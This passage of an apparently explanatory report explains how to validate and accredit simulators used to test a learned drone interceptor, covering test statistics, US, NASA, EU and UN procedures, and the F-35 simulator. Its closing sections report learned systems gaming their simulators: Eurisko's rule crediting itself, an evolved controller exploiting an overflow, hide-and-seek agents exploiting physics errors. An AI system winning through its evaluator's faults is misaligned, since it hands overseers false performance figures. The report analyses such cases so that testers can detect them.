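| Equivalence, 10-point limit | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Equivalence, 10-point limit | 82 | 81% | 0.3% |

Ten engagements are too few to pass the equivalence test even if the drone wins them all, because a drone with a real win rate of 80% would do that about 11% of the time. The smallest perfect record that would pass is 14 wins. The army's statement applies the limit to slow and fast attackers separately, which requires about 60 engagements for the slow ones and 140 for the fast ones. Reducing the limit to 5 points would raise the 82 engagements to about 280.

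If the army only wanted to know whether the interceptor meets the 72% requirement in conditions it can test, a live test of 30 engagements, requiring at least 26 wins, would be enough, with similar error rates. Validating the simulated win rate is worthwhile only if the army will also use the simulator for something else, such as estimating performance in conditions it can't fly in. Otherwise, it should probably use its live flights to measure detection ranges and miss distances, since it can learn a good deal about those from 20 flights.

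Testers can sometimes save flights by analysing the results after each one and stopping when the answer is clear. In one Department of Defense example, testers checking whether a system's failure rate is too high can stop after four failures in 11 runs, while a test of fixed length would need 50 runs. Testing takes longer when the system's failure rate is close to the limit.

### Random and systematic error

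Random error varies from run to run and shrinks as testers add runs. Systematic error stays the same however many they add. For a simulated win rate p from N runs, with a systematic error b, the expected squared error is

b² + p(1 − p)/N.

If the simulator gives a 90% win rate but the real rate is 75%, a million runs narrow the 95% confidence interval to between 89.9% and 90.1%. That interval looks convincing but is still about 15 points too high, because extra runs reduce only the sampling error. Live tests can have systematic errors too. If every target drone on the range flies slower than the enemy's, more flights against them won't correct the result.

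Testers should treat knowledge uncertainty, which comes from missing information, separately from randomness. Suppose intelligence staff put the attackers' top speed somewhere between 40 and 55 metres per second. The guidebook recommends nested sampling, which here means running a full set of random engagements at each of several speeds in that range. If the win rate falls from 91% at the lowest speed to 74% at the highest, testers should report both figures as a range. Averaging the rates would treat every speed as equally likely, which the intelligence staff never claimed. Testers then widen the 74% to 91% range to allow for the error they found when comparing the simulator with live flights.

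The interval also needs to match the requirement. The guidebook uses invented data for a missile warning system that must respond within 500 milliseconds at least 99% of the time. A confidence interval for the average response time flags two test conditions as too slow. A prediction interval, which covers a single future response, flags three. A tolerance interval, which covers 99% of responses, flags four. Only the tolerance interval addresses the requirement directly, so an official who saw only the confidence interval would have missed half of the problem conditions.

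### Validating a simulator in parts

Testers can often check parts of a simulator more cheaply than the whole. They can measure the interceptor's camera on a tripod, its motors on a test stand and its airframe in ordinary flight, without destroying a target. When live data are scarce, the Department of Defense's manual recommends validating each part and all the connections between parts.

The connections between models matter because a simulator can be inaccurate even when each of its models is accurate. The camera model might match the tripod tests, and the flight model might match the test flights. But when the real drone banks hard, the image blurs and the camera loses the attacker. Neither set of tests would show this, because the camera never moved in the tripod tests and had nothing to track in the test flights. Large simulators, such as the one for the F-35 fighter, combine many models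 and have many more connections to check.

Calculations that combine parts also tend to assume that the parts fail independently. The National Academies found that RAPTOR, a simulation of system reliability, would be useful only if that assumption was reasonable and earlier operational experience had given good estimates for each component. Suppose the army launches two interceptors at each attacker, and each has a 75% chance of stopping it. If they fail independently, at least one succeeds about 94% of the time. If low sun causes every failure and blinds both cameras together, the second interceptor adds nothing and the rate stays at 75%. The army can't distinguish these cases by testing single interceptors, so it would have to fly some in pairs.

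### Going beyond the live data

Every simulator worth using will be used in some conditions that nobody has tested. The manual tells testers to plan live flights to minimize extrapolation. It allows them to extrapolate from physical laws, but this suits some conditions much better than others.

Air density is a good candidate for extrapolation. Suppose all the live flights took place at sea level, but one depot is at 1,500 metres, where the air is about 14% less dense. At a given propeller speed, thrust falls by about the same proportion. Engineers know this relationship well and can confirm part of it on a test stand, so they can predict the drone's climb and acceleration at the depot with a stated margin of error. The margin has to allow for the motors, which may run at different speeds in thinner air.

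Extrapolating to stronger winds is harder. If the testers flew in winds of 2 to 8 metres per second, the simulator's error at 5 is probably similar to its error at nearby speeds. At 15, the motors may run out of spare thrust, and an increase of a few metres per second could take the drone from slightly inaccurate to uncontrollable. A metamodel fitted to the calmer flights would not predict this change, because it would continue their gentle trend.

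The weakest case is the control policy itself. No physical law predicts how a neural network trained on clear images will respond to a camera view through fog. Engineers can run the real policy on simulated fog, but the result then depends on how well the simulated images match real ones, which they haven't measured. The same problem applies to an enemy's choice of tactics. When live data are missing, the manual allows other evidence, including expert review and comparison with a more detailed simulator. This evidence can expose an implausible result, but expert judgement ranks lowest on the guidebook's 1-to-9 scale of how well a source of comparison represents reality. Predictions from basic physics rank 2, and real operational data rank 9. For fog, the army could fly a few real approaches without ramming anything, or exclude fog from the simulator's intended use.

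## How accreditation bodies decide a simulator is fit for purpose

A comparison with live flights measures a simulator's errors, such as a 15-metre error in the interceptor's detection range. In American defence programmes, the decision about whether those errors are acceptable is called accreditation. The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on simulators for operational testing sets out the steps that lead to it. The order of the steps matters because the test agency has to state its criteria before it sees how the simulator performs.

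### The American procedure

1. **Strategy.** The programme manager sets up a working group, which lists every simulator that the operational test will depend on, what each is for, its limits and the live data it needs. The list goes into the programme's master test plan.
2. **Accreditation plan.** The test agency writes down which measures the simulator must get right and how much uncertainty it will accept.
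3. **Validation plan.** The simulator's manager, who is responsible for developing and maintaining it, plans the comparison with live data. The plan covers the measures, the conditions, the number of trials and the reason for that number. It also has to name any condition that testers will hold fixed but that could change the results.
4. **Evidence.** Testers collect the live data and compare them with simulated runs, and the manager reports the differences and the remaining uncertainty.
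5. **Readiness review.** The agency checks whether the simulator is ready for the official runs.
6. **Accreditation.** The agency decides, and explains in a report how much the remaining uncertainty matters for the intended use. It may not accredit the simulator for any part of the operating envelope where validation is unfinished.
7. **Runs for record.** Testers run the simulated engagements that will stand in for live data in the official evaluation.
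8. **Independent review.** For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E analyses the validation data and the official runs itself, then decides how far to rely on them.

The interceptor's 900 wins would not count as runs for record. The company produced them before anyone had set criteria, so the test agency would have to accredit the simulator and run its own 1,000 engagements.

The manual sets no pass mark. One agency could let the simulated win rate exceed the real one by 10 percentage points, while another could allow only 5. For the interceptor, the first limit would require about 82 live engagements and the second about 280. Anyone judging an accreditation should therefore ask to see the accreditation plan and check that it was written before the live flights.

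DOT&E can waive the rule that a simulator must be accredited before the runs for record. A late programme has a reason to ask for a waiver. The risk is that the agency then knows whether the system won before it decides whether to accredit the simulator.

### Who holds each power

The manual divides the work with the Department of Defense's September 2024 instruction, which covers simulators of every kind.

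| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| General policy and standards for checking simulators | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering |
| Policy for checking simulators used in operational tests | DOT&E |
| Whether simulated foreign forces are accurate | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Whether a shared simulator represents a service's own forces accurately | The head of that service |
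| Money and time for the live tests that validation needs | Programme manager |
| Accreditation criteria, and the accreditation itself | The service's operational test agency |
| Simulation strategy, for programmes on the oversight list | DOT&E |
| Waivers and other exceptions, for programmes on the oversight list | DOT&E |

The test agency decides how much evidence is enough, but the programme manager, who answers for cost and schedule, pays for the flights that would supply it and so has more influence than the title suggests. DOT&E has fairly limited control over the validation plan. The simulator's manager must send DOT&E the plan at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the runs for record. DOT&E reviews the plan, but the manual requires its formal approval only for the broader strategy. If DOT&E thinks the validation was poor, its main remedy is to disregard the simulated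 results in its own evaluation.

DOT&E's powers in the last two rows apply only to programmes on its oversight list, as does the explicit rule that accreditation must come before the runs for record. A small, cheap interceptor may well not be on that list. The army's own test agency would then accredit the simulator, and nobody outside the army would have to check its work.

The company owns the interceptor's simulator. The manual therefore tells test agencies to work with the programme manager so that contracts give the government access to the company's simulators, test data and experts. An army that signs a contract without those terms may be unable to inspect the simulator it is supposed to accredit.

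### Accrediting part of the envelope

An agency can accredit a simulator for some uses and not others. Suppose the army can afford enough live flights to validate the interceptor's simulator against slow attackers, but not against fast ones. The agency accredits it for slow attackers only, and the runs for record give a 95% win rate against them. Allowing for the full 10-point error, the real rate is at least 85%.

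If one attacker in five is fast, then wins over slow attackers alone would stop 68% of all attackers. To reach 72%, the interceptor must also beat one fast attacker in five. The army could check this with ten live engagements against fast drones, requiring at least five wins. An interceptor with a true win rate of 20% against fast drones would pass about 3% of the time, and one with a true win rate of 60% would pass 83% of the time. So a limited accreditation and a short live test could together replace a full accreditation that the army can't afford.

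### Why the F-35 needed a simulator

The F-35 is a piloted fighter, not an autonomous system, but its simulator went through a long version of this process before the current manual existed, and DOT&E reported on it every year. In the Joint Simulation Environment, at a naval air station in Maryland, pilots in cockpits fly simulated F-35s against simulated enemies. The simulated aircraft run F-35 software.

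DOT&E explained in its annual report for fiscal 2020 that open-air ranges cannot reproduce the types and numbers of modern weapons that a major power would use. The F-35 programme had 16 emulators of modern air-defence radars, and it moved 13 of them from Nevada to California for four trials. DOT&E concluded that only the simulator, or a real war against such an enemy, could test the F-35 adequately.

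The test plan required 64 simulated trials:

- 11 of defending against enemy aircraft;
- 22 of defending against cruise missiles;
- 31 of attacking, which combined fighting enemy aircraft, striking targets on the ground and destroying air defences.

DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, in its fiscal 2022 annual report, put these simulator trials at 42% of all the mission trials the F-35 needed. That implies about 152 trials in total, with a little over half flown in real aircraft. The simulator filled a gap left by the test ranges, and the flown trials gave testers real data to compare with its results.

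### Six years of delay

Lockheed Martin, the F-35's manufacturer, originally ran the simulator project. In 2015 the programme office moved the project to a government team and expected the simulator to be ready in 2017. DOT&E's article for fiscal 2021 reported that the completion date had slipped by nearly a year for every year since. The team had underestimated how hard it would be to connect so many models, including Lockheed Martin's digital model of the aircraft, which engineers call "F-35 in a box". Three research institutions reviewed the project in May 2021 and concluded that it needed more money and staff.

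The programme office also put its training-systems branch in charge of the simulator. DOT&E objected in its 2020 report that the simulator still had to be accurate enough for scored tests. That concern was reasonable, since pilots can learn a lot from a simulator that gets an enemy missile's range slightly wrong, but the same error could change a test's score.

Progress came late in 2022, according to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre. The F-35's operational test team proposed what AFOTEC calls a "non-traditional" approach. Its testers joined the group verifying and validating the simulator and took over management of the whole simulator project. AFOTEC credits this with speeding up the accreditation.

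It also put the testers in an awkward position, because they could not finish their own test until somebody accredited the simulator they were now managing. NAVAIR's *Joint Simulation Environment (JSE)* (2022), a set of slides from the Navy command that helped build the simulator, had said that one benefit of government-led validation was that developers would not validate their own product. The testers were not the original developers, and they brought flight-test experience that the project seems to have lacked. Still, an official reading the accreditation would want to know that the testers had also managed the simulator.

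### How the simulator's parts passed

NAVAIR's slides describe a sensible way to decide which errors matter. For the defensive missions, the top measure was the share of enemy strike aircraft that failed to reach their weapon-release point. The next level down was how accurately the whole aircraft tracks a target, and the level below that was the accuracy of individual sensors, such as the radar. At each level, the team asked how much an error would change the measure above it and how often the error would arise.

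The interceptor's testers could do the same. A 15-metre error in the camera's detection range leaves the interceptor about a third of a second less to stop an attacker flying at 45 metres per second. That hardly matters if the interceptor usually has ten seconds to spare, but it could change a large share of the results if the interceptor often catches the attacker with half a second left.

For most individual parts, the F-35 team tested statistically whether the real and simulated data could have come from the same distribution. A part passed if the test found no significant difference and the team had a minimum amount of data. It then needed no further work unless users asked for more. As with the interceptor's live trials, finding no difference is weak evidence when there are few data, so the minimum mattered a lot. With ten real measurements and a very large number of simulated ones,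 the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a common test of this type, can pass a simulated radar even if the share of targets it detects beyond 50 kilometres is 40 percentage points higher than in the real data.

The team treated too little data as a failure. After either kind of failure, it assessed whether the difference could matter tactically and how to compensate for it.

A less obvious weakness was that the team matched real and simulated conditions using broad categories, such as high or low altitude and large or small target. According to the slides, it kept these categories vague on purpose to improve the chances of finding existing data that fitted. This reduces the number of flights needed, but "high altitude" could then cover real data from 9,000 metres and simulated data from 12,000. The 2024 manual has a stricter rule on comparable data.

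Defense News' *F-35 production decision won't come until end of fiscal 2023* reported that there were 88 packages of evidence for the components of the F-35 simulator. By October 2022, the accreditation authority had rated 74% of the component packages as likely to pass, according to DOT&E's article for that year. By then, the team was focusing on whether the models worked correctly together.

### Accreditation with 65 open deficiencies

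After eight years of government work on the simulator, the F-35 Executive Committee accredited it "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, on the recommendation of the operational test agencies. DOT&E's article for fiscal 2023 reported that 65 deficiencies against the simulator's requirements remained open. They affected the models of the F-35 itself, the simulated battlefield, and other friendly and enemy systems. DOT&E reviewed the team's plans for working around them and allowed the official trials to go ahead because it judged that they would still be adequate. Pilots finished the last of the 64 trials on 21 September.

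The number 65 is hard to interpret because DOT&E's public article doesn't identify which deficiencies were serious. A deficiency might be a flickering cockpit display or a missile that flies too far. There is some reason to trust the decision, since DOT&E had criticised the simulator for years and could have refused. The team had also sorted the faults by importance, and by October 2022 only two that it considered essential to fix remained. But the faults were in the parts of the simulator that largely determine who wins.

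The fair test would be to ask, for each open deficiency, whether correcting it could have changed the outcome of any trial. DOT&E may have done this, but its February 2024 final report is classified. Outsiders know that officials accepted the simulator's limitations, but can't check whether that decision was right.

### What the accreditation led to

According to DOT&E's article for fiscal 2024, the classified report went to the Pentagon's acquisition board, and the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment approved full-rate production in March 2024. Defense News reported that the decision was originally due in December 2019 and that the simulator caused the repeated delays.

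The delays did little to slow the F-35's production or fielding. The Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready for operations in 2015, and Lockheed Martin had built 628 for the American services by the end of September 2023. FLYING's *Snowballing Delays In F-35 Development Lead To Increased DOD Risk, GAO Says* reported GAO's warning that the Pentagon was buying F-35s at nearly the full rate while the tests were still waiting for the simulator. The government had largely made its choice before it had the simulated results, and acting on unfavorable ones would have been very expensive. An army that wants its simulator to influence a fielding decision needs to have it accredited before placing large orders.

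The trials also covered only part of what users need, because a simulated air battle can't show whether enough aircraft will be available to fly their missions. Over the year to September 2023, an average of 51% of American F-35s were available to fly at least one kind of mission, against a target of 65%, and only 30% could perform every mission assigned to them.

DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, from its annual report for fiscal 2025, says the simulated aircraft in the 2023 trials had the 30S02 configuration. The simulator's version numbers follow the aircraft's, so this appears to correspond to the 30R02 software that testers flew in 2018 and 2019. The services had been using 30R07 since May 2022. Matching the software of the earlier flights made the simulator easier to validate, but it meant the official results described an aircraft several updates behind the one in service.

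The next accreditation, for 30R08, has also slipped. In 2024 the programme planned to complete it in fiscal 2026. A year later the plan was early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, with accreditation at a second site in Nevada by the end of September 2027. The software was also late, needing at least 13 versions instead of the planned three. If the new date holds, testers will have an accredited simulator for this software about five years after its first developmental flight. DOT&E also called it unacceptable that the programme had ordered only one update of the simulated aircraft beyond a release planned for 2026.

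This would be a serious problem for the interceptor, whose manufacturer might release new flight software every few weeks. The army would have to decide in advance which changes require new validation. A change to the battery display probably wouldn't, but a newly trained control policy would, because it might make the interceptor fly in ways the earlier comparison never covered.

The F-35's simulator is easier to trust than the interceptor's in one respect, because its pilots learned to fly in real aircraft as well as simulators and could tell the team when something looked wrong. The interceptor's control policy was not trained in real flight and cannot report when the simulated air behaves unrealistically.

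### Learned control policies fall outside the AI manual

The Department of Defense has a separate manual, also from December 2024, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced methods. The department promises to update the manual once test procedures for those methods mature.

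This divides the interceptor in two. Its camera software probably learned to recognise drones from labelled pictures, so the manual covers it. Its control policy learned by reinforcement learning, so the manual doesn't. The general rules on operational testing still apply to the whole drone, and the agency still has to accredit the simulator. What the control policy loses is a set of protections designed for learned software:

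- The test agency keeps an independent set of test data that the developer never sees, including unusual and erroneous inputs.
- Testers get access to the training data and to technical details of the model.
- Test plans record when and how the developer retrains the model, and which tests to repeat afterwards.
- Testers support monitoring after fielding and watch for changes in the data that the system receives.

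Excluding policies that learned by trial and error is honest, because nobody has settled how to test them. But the simulator matters most for this type of software, because a policy that needs millions of engagements can hardly practise anywhere else. A supervised camera program, by contrast, can learn from real photographs.

An agency could apply most of these protections anyway. For the interceptor, the independent test data would be attack routes, weather and terrain that the company has never seen. Ideally the agency would test the interceptor on these in a simulator that the company didn't build.

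### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The last step of the American procedure requires DOT&E to have people who can redo the analysis, and Hegseth's cuts of May 2025 left it with far fewer. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) repeats the figure of 126 civilian positions before the cuts, but the positions in GAO's report add up to 89, and a defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people, 12 of them military. On any of these counts, the cut to 30 removed well over half of the civilian staff. The group for land and expeditionary warfare, which would probably handle an army's interceptor, went from 19 positions to 4 and then up to 5.

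Hegseth wrote in his memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The services' own agencies still do the testing, and former officials said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) that the quality of DOT&E's second opinions might suffer but safety might not. GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes.

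Critics doubt both the reasoning behind the cuts and the motive for them. In August 2026, members of the Senate and House armed services committees wrote to Hegseth that the Pentagon had still not produced any analysis to justify the cuts. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said that DOT&E's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile-defence system, had partly triggered the cuts.

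For simulators, the loss of outside experts may matter more than the loss of staff. Hegseth's memo ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose statisticians wrote much of the guidance on comparing simulated and live results. The institute also held the Pentagon's raw test data, which DOT&E's staff could not access for about two months. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, notes that contractors had traditionally filled gaps in the staff's expertise. Few officials overseeing dozens of weapons will have time to check whether a validation test with ten flights could have detected a 15-point error.

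GAO described other effects in June 2026:

- The office lost its senior civilian deputies, whose rank had helped it deal with the military on more equal terms.
- Staff had less secure workspace for classified programmes.
- Staff worried that the services could use faster acquisition routes to avoid some testing requirements.

Much of this evidence comes from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office, and it concerns the risk of missed problems. GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts, or any simulator that an agency wrongly accredited. Such failures would take years to appear, though, and the office that used to publish them has taken its annual reports offline. The figure of 65 open deficiencies and most of what the public knows about the F-35's simulator come from those reports.

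Congress has pushed back against the cuts to DOT&E. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, and to fund support from outside research centres. In June 2026 DOT&E was still analysing how many people it needed. The committee members asked Hegseth in August to reverse the cuts and restore the reports.

### NASA, the European Union and the United Nations

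Other bodies face the same decision about spacecraft and driverless cars, and they have divided the work differently.

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B (2024), rates the evidence for a simulator from 0 to 4 on several factors, such as verification, validation, input data quality and how well analysts understand the uncertainty. For validation, the highest level requires agreement with data from the real system in its real operating environment. NASA developed the original version of the standard after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Engineers had used a model of debris damage far outside the conditions under which it had been tested.

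The interceptor's simulator might score well on verification and poorly on validation, and an official would see both scores. NASA sets no universal passing level. Each project works with engineers whose authority is independent of it to decide which simulators matter enough to need the full process and what levels they should reach. Analysts must also tell the decision-maker if the simulator missed any of its acceptance criteria or they used it outside its limits. This reporting rule is the most useful idea for an army to borrow. Under it, a simulator with 65 open deficiencies could still inform a decision, but analysts would have to include the warnings with the results.

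EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer that uses simulation to support its application must show that its "virtual toolchain", meaning the simulator and everything connected to it, is credible. The regulation breaks credibility down into capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The manufacturer has to describe the simulator's limits, the experience of the people who built and used it, the checks on the code, and the comparison with physical tests. It must also justify the measures and accuracy threshold it chooses.

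A national approval authority then judges the case, usually with help from an independent testing organisation called a technical service. The authority reviews the documents and can require physical tests to check them. As in the American defence system, passing means persuading a particular body that the simulator is accurate enough for a particular use.

The EU's approach closely follows United Nations guidelines on testing automated driving, which combine simulation with track tests, tests on real roads, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. The UN's newer global regulation on automated driving systems, which its working party on automated vehicles prepared for adoption in 2026, builds on those guidelines. It requires manufacturers to have a safety case, which is a structured argument like the interceptor's assurance case, and a system for managing safety throughout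 the vehicle's life. European authorities approve vehicles before sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and regulators can act afterwards.

| Rules | Who judges the simulator | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| US defence manual | The service's test agency, with DOT&E reviewing programmes on its list | Meeting criteria that the agency set in advance for one intended use |
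| NASA-STD-7009B | The project and its independent technical authority | Reaching levels that the project chose, with any shortfalls reported |
| EU 2022/1426 | A national approval authority | Convincing the authority that the manufacturer's thresholds are justified and met |
| UN regulation | An approval authority, or the manufacturer where countries use self-certification | A credible simulator as part of a wider safety case |

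The American manual is better than the EU's car rules in one respect, because it has the test agency set the criteria instead of the manufacturer. But car simulators are easier to check against reality. A carmaker can record thousands of hours of ordinary traffic and see whether its simulated drivers brake and change lanes like real ones. The army can film this year's attack drones to check its simulator, but the enemy may change the drones afterwards.

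## Checking whether wins come from errors in the simulator

Accreditation shows that a simulator is accurate enough in the conditions that testers compared with real flights, but a learned control policy can leave those conditions. Training rewards any action that raises the simulated score, so if the simulator scores an unusual manoeuvre too highly, training tends to produce that manoeuvre, even if no pilot or tester ever flew it. Engineers call it simulator exploitation when a policy wins because the simulator gets something wrong or leaves something out.

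### How training finds the errors

Suppose the interceptor can attack head-on or from close behind. Over a real depot, head-on attacks would stop 80% of attackers, while attacks from behind would stop only 50% because the attacker's wake throws the interceptor off course. The simulator's time steps are so coarse that it misses about three in ten head-on hits, so it scores head-on attacks at 56%. It doesn't model the wake, so it scores attacks from behind at 90%. The interceptor therefore learns to attack from behind, and the company reports a 90% win rate for a drone that would win only 50% of its real engagements.

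If engineers wrote a policy by hand and didn't tune it in the simulator, some simulator errors would cost it wins and others would add wins, so the effects might partly cancel. Training removes that protection because it steers the policy away from the errors that cost wins and towards those that add them. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a 2021 review, traces the term "reality gap" to researchers who suspected in 2010 that the solutions that score best in simulation often rely on what the simulator models badly.

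Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured how far a policy can stray from the data used to train its simulator. The simulator was a neural network that predicts the next state of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Singh trained copies of it on 10,000 recorded time steps of walking with no falls, then trained control policies inside those copies. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of episodes there, but in all 80 episodes in a separate physics simulator that stood in for the real robot. In the learned simulator, their movements were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy that could walk.

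Singh adjusted a working version of the simulator to match the test physics. All 18 adjusted copies scored better on validation, predicting recorded walking over short periods more accurately than the original did, but policies trained in 13 of them still failed. All the copies came from one original and no real robot was tested, but the result shows why matching ordinary flights isn't enough for the interceptor's simulator.

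### Cases from 1981 to 2026

In 1981 Douglas Lenat entered a program called Eurisko in the national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the program fought about 10,000 simulated battles and adjusted its fleets after each one. Most human players brought about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In its first battle it lost 50 ships and destroyed 19 of the enemy's 20. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. Eurisko got the idea from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round.

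Eurisko won easily. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament, but Eurisko won again. The organisers then asked Lenat not to come back. Lenat had helped by weeding out bad ideas each morning, and he gave himself 60% of the credit.

Those wins were genuine because the tournament used the rules that Eurisko had practised under. The same 10,000 battles would be nearly worthless as evidence about real warships. Eurisko also produced a plainly false success. Lenat noticed that the program kept raising its estimate of the value of one of its new rules. The rule only found the most valuable concepts and listed itself as their creator.

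Robert Feldt's 1997 case is closer to the interceptor's. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how he designed software for stopping aircraft on a carrier's deck using an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best-scoring candidates. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums that slow the aircraft. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much force on it or the pilot.

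Feldt expected slow progress, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator stored the force on the aircraft as a number with a maximum value. When the force exceeded that maximum, the number rolled over to zero, like a car's odometer. A controller that braked hard enough to wreck the aircraft could therefore score as if it had applied no force. Feldt first looked for bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, and turned to the simulator only when he found none.

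Agents trained with reinforcement learning find errors of this kind too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders found a different error that let them push a ramp through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it, by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle.

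Military simulators have similar faults. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes early experiments in which a learning agent found that it could drive armoured vehicles across impassable terrain. The researchers concluded that a learning agent can help find a simulator's faults. A test agency could train one for that purpose before accrediting anything.

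*The Open Ant* (2026) describes an error in the simulator for the Open Ant, a cheap four-legged research robot. In early experiments, policies earned high simulated scores by jittering the robot's feet very fast, which slid the simulated robot forward but didn't work on the real one. The team then sent rapid commands to the simulated motors, without using a learned policy, and adjusted the model of contact between foot and floor until the simulated robot stopped sliding.

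### Telling a false win from a real surprise

A strange manoeuvre that wins in simulation may also work in reality. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unusual that, as its lead researcher recalled, some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped win the game, and people now study it. AlphaGo had learned mostly from simulated games, but simulated Go has the same rules as real Go, so the move could not have come from errors in simulated physics.

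Engineers can check a win by writing down how it happens and which simulator features it depends on, then finding out whether the real world has those features. If they can't tell, they should correct or remove the suspect feature and run the same engagements again. If the win disappears, it was false, at least for that policy. A live trial is still needed if the win remains, because the correction may also be wrong.

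For the interceptor, the explanation might be that it approaches from behind, where the closing speed is low and it has time to aim. That would work over a real depot if the air behind the attacker were smooth, so the attacker's wake is the feature that needs checking. The explanation might also show that the wins depend on a habit of the scripted attackers, which calls for a different kind of test. The head-on gun attacks in AlphaDogfight, a simulated air-combat contest held in 2020, raise the same question.

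A surprising strategy can work in reality and still be unacceptable. Dharna and colleagues describe a learned controller for a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets. On the real machine, the controller impressed the physicists by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team not to use the method again. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully. The first controller would have passed if a live trial had been the only check, so someone who knows the hardware also has to look at how a controller wins.

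### The optimiser's curse

A simulated record can mislead even if no single manoeuvre looks wrong. Suppose the company trained 100 versions of the interceptor, each of which would win 77.5% of real engagements, and submitted the one with the most simulated wins. Each version flies a little differently, so the simulator's error in estimating the win rate differs too. Across versions, these errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

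The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, on average. The best-looking version will therefore show about

77.5 + 2.5 × 5 = 90%.

| Versions trained | Expected simulated win rate of the best-looking one | Its real win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 77.5% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 77.5% |
| 1,000 | 93.7% | 77.5% |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it is general. The proof is short. Let r be a version's real win rate and s its simulated one, and suppose that s is right on average for each version. Call the version with the highest simulated rate c (for chosen) and the one with the highest real rate b (for best). By definition, s_c is never lower than s_b. Taking averages over the simulator's errors,

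E[s_c] ≥ E[s_b] = r_b ≥ E[r_c].

Even if the simulator's estimates are unbiased for every version, choosing the version with the highest simulated win rate introduces a bias. On average, the chosen version's simulated win rate is at least as high as its real one, and it is strictly higher whenever errors can change which version comes first.

Running another 1,000 engagements in the same simulator won't reveal this systematic error, because the winner will score about 90% again. The drone in this example still meets the army's 72% requirement, but by 5.5 points instead of 18. An official who saw only the 90% score couldn't be sure that the drone met the requirement at all. If all 100 versions really won 70% of their engagements and the errors had a standard deviation of 8 points, the highest-scoring version would also show about 90%, but it would fall short of the requirement.

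The army should therefore ask for the scores of every version the company tried. In the first case they would average 77.5%, and in the second 70%. These scores won't reveal an error that raises all of them together, and the number of finished versions understates the amount of selection, because training itself selects for high scores at every step. The request is still worth making because it takes almost no effort.

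The curse is weaker when the options really do differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) kept that finding while replacing some of the paper's figures, which were wrong because of an error in their own simulation model. A common remedy is to pull each score towards the average m of all the versions:

estimated real rate = m + w(s − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the versions' real win rates and σ is that of the simulator's errors. In the example τ is zero, so w is zero and every version's real win rate is estimated at 77.5%. If the real rates also had a standard deviation of 5 points, w would be one half, and a version that won 90% in simulation would have an estimated real win rate of about 84%. τ and σ are hard to find because simulated scores reflect only their combined effect. To separate them, the army would need live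 results for several versions, including some mediocre ones.

The Open Ant team trained 2,304 policies in simulation, then ran ten of them on the real robot for ten minutes each. The ten ranged from the best in simulation to much slower ones. All of them walked in the right direction, but the best one in simulation came sixth on the real robot.

### Domain randomisation

The same bias arises while a single policy is training. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it simulation optimisation bias. Let θ be the policy's settings and ξ the simulator's, such as drag or camera range. J(θ) is the policy's average score over all the values that ξ might take. Training can use only n sampled values, so it maximises the average score over those, Ĵₙ(θ). The bias is

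E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0,

where each maximum is over all policies. It can't be negative because the policy that training finds scores at least as well on the sampled values as the truly best policy does, and the truly best policy's sampled score is right on average. The error in the real win rate can be larger still, because the policy that training finds may not be the best one.

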